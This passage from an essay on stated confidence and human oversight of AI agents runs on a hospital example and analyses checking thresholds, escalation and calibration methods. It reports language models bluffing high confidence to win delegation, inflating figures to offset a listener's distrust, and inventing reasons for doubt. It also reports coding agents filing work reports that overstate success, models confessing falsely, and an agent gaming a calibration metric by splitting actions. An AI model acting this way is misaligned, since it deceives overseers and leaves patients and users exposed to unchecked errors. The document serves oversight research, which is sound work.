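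The defence works for words but not for numbers. "Probably" has no agreed figure, so an assistant that picks the hedge most readers take to mean 80% is translating, and it could tell the nurse so without spoiling the result. "90% sure" already has a meaning, so an assistant that is 80% sure says something false when it uses that phrase. The method also depends on concealment. If the assistant explained that it says 90% because she discounts what it tells her, she would know that it meant 80%, and inflating the figure would be pointless.

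An explanation can also convey the right level of confidence but give made-up reasons for it. To produce hesitant explanations, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to explain why they were not sure. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, then wrote that they might be moving in different directions. If the model's token confidence was low, a reader would be right to be less confident in the answer, but the doubt about direction was made up. The reward used for training in *LACIE* has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalise an invented memory that helps a listener accept a right answer.

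Compensating for a listener's bias causes practical problems too. A colleague who takes the same 90% at face value will be ten points overconfident. The nurse's bias may also change. In *Learning to Trust (2026)*, participants learned over repeated use to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, even when the AI was overconfident or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The nurse could likewise learn to stop discounting an honest assistant's figures, as long as she finds out which answers were right. An assistant that compensates gives her no reason to learn this, and if she learns it from another tool, that assistant's 90% will mislead her.

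A developer may also care whether the listener keeps using the product. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user sees how the agent performs only on the tasks she delegates. The paper proves that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after reporting high confidence, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

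When they put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this way of reporting lost 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating. About 71% of that loss came from information that was missing from the reports, so even a shrewd user could not recover it. In this respect bluffing is worse than compensation. If an assistant says 90% only when it means 80%, anyone who knows the rule can convert the figure back, but if it says 90% about both safe and risky tasks, no one can tell them apart from the figure.

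Compensation and ordinary overconfidence both produce answers marked 90% that are right 80% of the time, so checking the stated figures alone can't distinguish them. A hospital would also have to ask its nurses how sure they were after reading each reply. If their beliefs average 80%, the assistant's exaggeration is cancelling out their distrust, and if they average 90%, the nurses are believing a figure that is too high.

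## What an overseer needs from stated confidence

An overseer is a person or system that decides whether to accept, check or stop what an AI system does. The nurse oversees one answer at a time. Suppose the hospital also lets the assistant work as an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The assistant changes dosing times in the medication records and deletes old prescriptions, and it states its confidence before each action. A supervisor can't review every action, so she uses the stated confidence to choose which ones to review.

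### When to accept, check or stop

Let p be the chance that an action is right, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of a check. Accepting the action carries an expected harm of (1 − p)H. If a check catches every error, the supervisor should check whenever

(1 − p)H > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/H.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this cut-off gives the lowest expected cost if confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias raises the expected cost and a larger bias raises it more. Confidence that is always ten points too high has the same effect as a cut-off that is ten points too low.

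Stopping an action avoids the harm and the cost of the check but gives up the benefit B of a right action. Checking is better than stopping only if pB > c. With a harm H of 1,000, a checking cost c of 50 and a benefit B of 100, the supervisor should accept actions that are more than 95% likely to be right, check those between 50% and 95%, and stop those below 50%. If nobody is free to check, she should accept an action only when pB > (1 − p)H, which here means above about 91%.

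Someone has to quantify the harm of a missed error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, estimates the cost from the customers a business would lose. That estimate leaves out harm to the people who saw the content.

Reviewers also miss errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that if an action still has a chance r of being wrong after review, the cut-off becomes 1 − r − c/H. With r = 0.03, the supervisor's cut-off falls from 95% to 92%, and if r is large enough, checking is never worthwhile. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors people miss, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that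 review can become a habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having a human overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that long use of automation erodes the skills that checking requires.

### A perfectly calibrated 96%

In one month the agent takes 1,000 actions and states 96% confidence in each. Of these, 900 are routine changes to dosing times, where an error causes 10 units of harm. The other 100 are irreversible deletions, where an error causes 1,000 units.

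| | Actions | Right | Wrong | Harm if all accepted | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 900 | 891 (99%) | 9 | 90 | 45,000 |
| Deletions | 100 | 69 (69%) | 31 | 31,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 40 | 31,090 | 50,000 |

The agent's overall calibration is perfect because it states 96% confidence and is right 96% of the time. A supervisor who relies on that figure expects each deletion to cause 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 in harm. A check costs 50, so she accepts every deletion unchecked. But 31 of the 100 deletions are wrong, so the true expected harm is 310 per deletion. Checking all 100 would cost 5,000 and prevent 31,000 in harm if the checks caught every error, a net saving of 26,000. Checking would still be worthwhile if it caught only six of the errors.

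The supervisor needs confidence calibrated separately for actions with different stakes, as Höltgen's result on equal utilities implies. Höltgen also proves that roughly equal utilities are enough for roughly correct predictions, so the hospital could sort actions into a few levels, such as changes that do little harm, changes that staff can reverse and changes that they can't.

### Tool calls with unequal risks

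A tool call is an instruction that a model writes for another program to carry out. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) contrast a model that gives the user a wrong fact by looking up Venus Williams's tennis record instead of Serena's with one that is asked to remove a single file and writes a command that erases the whole file system.

They give an agent 1 point for a correct call and 0 for not acting. A wrong call loses 1/9 of a point at low risk, 1 point at medium risk and 9 points at high risk. By the same reasoning as for the supervisor, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 10%, 50% or 90% respectively.

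Their method, MICE, reads a preliminary version of the call from each layer of the model and measures how similar each is to the final version. A small classifier, fitted to 1,500 graded calls, combines these similarities with the call's token confidence. The researchers compared the best version of MICE with plain token confidence and with token confidence that they had recalibrated on the same graded calls. The average scores per call at high risk were:

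| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | −0.323 | −0.579 | −1.528 |
| Token confidence, recalibrated | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

With plain token confidence, the agent did much worse than if it had never acted. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to between 0.027 and 0.050, about the same as for MICE, but the agent still scored no higher than it would have by refusing every call. MICE did better because it separated right calls from wrong ones, but the gain at high risk was small and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant.

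Subramani and colleagues also tested MICE on each of the 50 tools after fitting the classifier on the other 49. Its results fell to about the level that simple recalibration reached on all 50. A hospital that gives its agent a new tool should expect a similar loss until staff have graded some calls to that tool.

An agent has to judge whether to use a tool as well as whether its final answer is right. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can be overconfident in one of these judgements and underconfident in the other, so one correction can't fix both.

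### Agents that decide when to escalate

The hospital could let the agent apply the checking rule itself and escalate doubtful actions to the supervisor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice. The models predicted decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would call a comment toxic, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. In most tests the prompt told them how accurate such predictions were.

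The models applied very different cut-offs. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without being told the accuracy. For GPT-5-mini this estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but as with the 96% agent, large errors cancelled out in the average. The estimate was as much as 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

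If a wrong decision costs four times as much as escalating, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Telling the models these costs helped mainly when they could also reason first. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 62% of cases with neither the costs nor reasoning, 64% with the costs alone, 62% with reasoning alone and 79% with both. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained it to write out the expected cost, it chose correctly in almost every test, including on a kind of decision it had not trained on. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it then chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The calculation is easy to teach, but the model still needs an accurate figure for its chance of being right.

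Agents' own estimates of p are often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. Agents' estimates before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, though not always significantly. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests an explanation, which is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that retrieve evidence made agents overconfident, while tools that verify results kept their confidence better calibrated.

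An agent's actions may also not match its stated confidence. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48. The hospital therefore has to audit both the confidence the agent states and what it does at each confidence level.

### What weak discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, near the lower end of what they found in published studies. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, that share would still be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

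An overseer can send the withheld answers to a reviewer instead of discarding them. In the simulation, 750 of the 1,000 answers are right, so at least 390 of the reviewer's checks would only confirm a correct answer. These checks add expense, and a long run of correct answers could get the reviewer into the habit of approving everything.

Real reviewers face much the same problem. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to work out the sequence of treatments that 136 patients had received. It measured how many patients clinicians would have to review to bring the error rate among the rest down to 5%. They would have to review 82% of patients in random order, 62% if they started with the cases in which the model stated the least confidence, and 45% if they used a score based on the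 evidence in the records. The model had rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 in 96% of its judgements, so its ratings gave clinicians little basis for deciding which cases to review first.

Signals from inside a model can help reviewers find errors when its output shows little sign of them. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), reviewers could check 20% of a model's answers about financial documents. Using a probe of the model's activations to choose those answers caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than using P(True) for Qwen3-8B, and 12 points more for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did no better than a combination of scores from the model's output.

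The most doubtful answers are not always the best ones to check. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should also consider the impact of an error, the resources a check requires and whether they could act on what they find. But in its test with a 20% review budget, ranking answers this way and ranking them by risk alone almost tied on one of its two measures.

### Six requirements and five candidates

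The supervisor's problem leads to six requirements for stated confidence:

- **Truth on the cases being overseen.** Wrong deletions do the harm, so p has to be the share of right actions in this hospital's records.
- **Calibration within levels of harm.** The agent's 96% was right overall but 27 points too high for deletions.
- **Discrimination.** Suppose 50 of the deletions are right 98% of the time and the other 50 are right 40% of the time. A supervisor who could tell them apart would check only the second 50. Her checks and the one remaining error would cost 3,500, compared with 5,000 for checking all 100.
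- **Stability when tasks change.** If 300 of next month's 1,000 actions are deletions, the same agent will be right 90% of the time instead of 96%.
- **Resistance to a model that learns to satisfy the metric.** An agent that made 100 routine changes and 100 deletions would be right 84% of the time, so it would look overconfident at 96%. If it learned to split each routine change into nine smaller ones, equally reliable, it would look perfectly calibrated again without making any deletion safer.
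- **Checkability where the overseer can't grade the answer.** The supervisor may not find out that a deleted prescription was still in use until a patient misses a dose.

The five candidate standards compare as follows:

| | Training text | Model's own repeated answers | Fixed question set | Questions like the user's | Listener's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth on these cases | Only if the text is true | No | Only if the cases are similar | Yes | Yes, for these listeners |
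| Levels of harm | No | No | No | Yes, if they are among the groups | Yes, if counted by stakes |
| Discrimination | Partly | Good when answers vary | Not required | Partly | Not required |
| Stability | Weak | Fairly good | Weak | Needs new graded cases | Weak |
| Resistance to gaming | Good before post-training | Weak | Partly | Better with fresh cases | Weak |
| Checkable without grading | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

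Calibration to training text is hard to game because a model can lower its log loss only by predicting text better. But the loss doesn't measure harm. The hospital also uses a post-trained assistant, whose probabilities may no longer match the text.

A fixed question set shows whether an agent's confidence is related to its accuracy, and a proper scoring rule also discourages the agent from misreporting its confidence. But if the test includes no deletions, neither helps an overseer judge how much to rely on the agent's confidence that a deletion is safe.

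A supervisor decides what to check based on what she believes, so the calibration of her beliefs is the measure most closely tied to that decision. It is still a poor training target, because the agent can score well by exaggerating its confidence to a sceptical supervisor.

### The case for correctness within groups

Calibration to correctness on similar cases gives the p for the checking rule. If the hospital treats deletions as their own group, it learns that they are right 69% of the time, which is low enough under the rule that the supervisor should check them. Manggala and colleagues correct the stated confidence outside the model, using only that confidence and the model's questions and answers, so a hospital could do the same with an assistant whose internals it can't see.

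Twenty graded deletions would be enough to reveal the problem here, because an agent that is right 69% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of getting all 20 right. Showing that deletions are safe to accept takes more. For 95% confidence that more than 95% are right, the hospital needs 59 graded deletions with no errors. If a wrong deletion did a harm of 10,000, the cut-off would be 99.5% and the hospital would need 598. The most harmful actions therefore need the most evidence, but they are often the rarest.

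Grading more cases up front can save work later. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested automated judges that escalate a verdict when their confidence is below a cut-off and accept the rest. With a cautious method for setting the cut-off, the median share of escalated verdicts fell from 32% with 96 graded cases to 13% with 384.

Every check the supervisor makes also produces a graded case, so checking all deletions at first serves both purposes. Once she starts accepting some without checking, she should still check a random few of the ones she would otherwise accept. Otherwise she would collect no evidence about them and wouldn't notice if they became less reliable.

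Where people can't grade the answers, Manggala and colleagues allow another language model to grade them. The corrected figure then estimates how often that model marks an answer correct, and any mistake the two models share counts as a right answer.

### The case for faithfulness

Faithfulness is the match between a model's stated confidence and its own uncertainty. The hospital can check it for each action separately, without grading the actions. It can therefore do so on the day it adds a new tool, by having the agent propose each action several times in a copy of the records. Yona and colleagues argue that expressing uncertainty honestly becomes a safety requirement as models' outputs become harder for users to verify.

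The weakness is that an agent can settle on the wrong action. Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had four models try to fix each of 50 software bugs five times, and used the projects' own tests to check each fix. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every attempt, but only 44% worked. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes failed, and these made up 68% of all its failures. The equivalent share was 80% for Llama 4 Maverick, 40% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which more often submitted nothing.

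Mehta concludes that the models repeat the same misreading of a bug, so monitoring for consistency would find nothing wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the fixes fail. He compared the failed fixes for one bug with fixes for unrelated bugs, which would differ more anyway, and the average textual overlap among the failed ones was only 0.18 to 0.39. An overseer who compared what the five fixes did, rather than only counting whether the agent submitted something, might have found some disagreement.

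An agent can also easily satisfy faithfulness by making its answers more uniform, even if they are no more correct. Yu and colleagues show that their calibration reward, which scores the agreement between a model's answers, doesn't directly reward becoming more correct. When accuracy is low, the reward can change how much the answers agree without improving their correctness. To prevent this, they add a separate reward for correct answers, which again requires an answer key.

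### Agents that report their own errors

An agent could also help its overseer by admitting mistakes after it has acted. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training covered only factual errors, but the model also became much more willing to disclose other things when questioned, including instructions it had been told to keep secret.

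The training deliberately taught the model to give some wrong answers. Admitting an error is a matter of honesty if the model knows it made one, but an agent that mistakenly believes a prescription is obsolete doesn't know there is an error to admit. Yona and colleagues cite a similar result from Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess. The models learned to confess intentional violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally. That would explain the result, though a confession method that worked better on factual errors would count against this explanation.

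Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four kinds of behaviour that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A hospital would have to measure how often an agent confesses falsely before treating its confessions as evidence.

Without special training, agents' reports on their work are often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database error, but its code threw away every command that was supposed to create the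 missing tables. Reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents mentioned about one action in eleven across 5,851 sessions.

An overseer can check part of such a report even when nobody can grade the outcome. For example, the hospital's logs show whether the agent looked up a patient's current prescriptions before deleting one. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that compares each claim with the record of the session. It scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when it was just asked to find false claims.

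### Faithful reports with an outside correction

Faithfulness and correctness within groups have largely opposite strengths, so a hospital could try to use both. The agent would report how settled it is on each action, and the hospital would convert that report into a chance that the action is right, using graded cases with the same level of harm as the action.

Return to the 100 deletions, and suppose the agent now reports its agreement with itself faithfully. It states 97% for 70 of them and 60% for the other 30. The hospital's graded cases show that deletions like the first 70 are right 81% of the time (57 of 70) and deletions like the other 30 are right 40% of the time (12 of 30). With the earlier values of 100 for a right deletion, 1,000 for the harm of a wrong one and 50 for a check, the results are:

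| Confidence the supervisor uses | The 70 deletions | The 30 deletions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 96% | Accept | Accept | −24,100 |
| Faithful report alone | Accept at 97% | Check at 60% | −7,600 |
| Past accuracy of deletions alone | Check at 69% | Check at 69% | 1,900 |
| Faithful report, corrected | Check at 81% | Stop at 40% | 2,200 |

The combination does best, but most of the improvement comes from the graded cases. The faithful report adds 300 because it identifies 30 deletions that are not worth checking. It adds more when checks are scarce. If the supervisor has time for only 35 checks and stops the rest, she gains 665 by choosing deletions at random and 1,100 by choosing from those with the higher corrected figure.

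Experiments with agents support the division of labour, though they start from ordinary confidence scores rather than reports trained to be faithful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before it works as a probability. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) combines a model's confidence with other clues to whether a stored fact is wrong, such as the fact's age and source. It fits the combination to known outcomes, then weighs the resulting risk against unequal losses, such as sending a message to the wrong person. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fit an outside correction to features of an agent's whole run, which improved calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks.

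The correction applies only to the agent whose actions the hospital graded. If the developer retrains the agent to give more uniform answers, the agent may state 97% for 90 deletions instead of 70, and the old 81% will no longer apply to them. The hospital would have to grade new cases after each update. It should also keep those cases out of the agent's training, so that the agent can't learn which reports get an action accepted.

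When nobody can grade an action, even later, the supervisor has only the agent's uncorrected report of its confidence. Low confidence is still a good reason to check or stop the action, but high confidence shows that the agent would probably do the same thing again, which isn't enough reason to accept a deletion that no one can undo.
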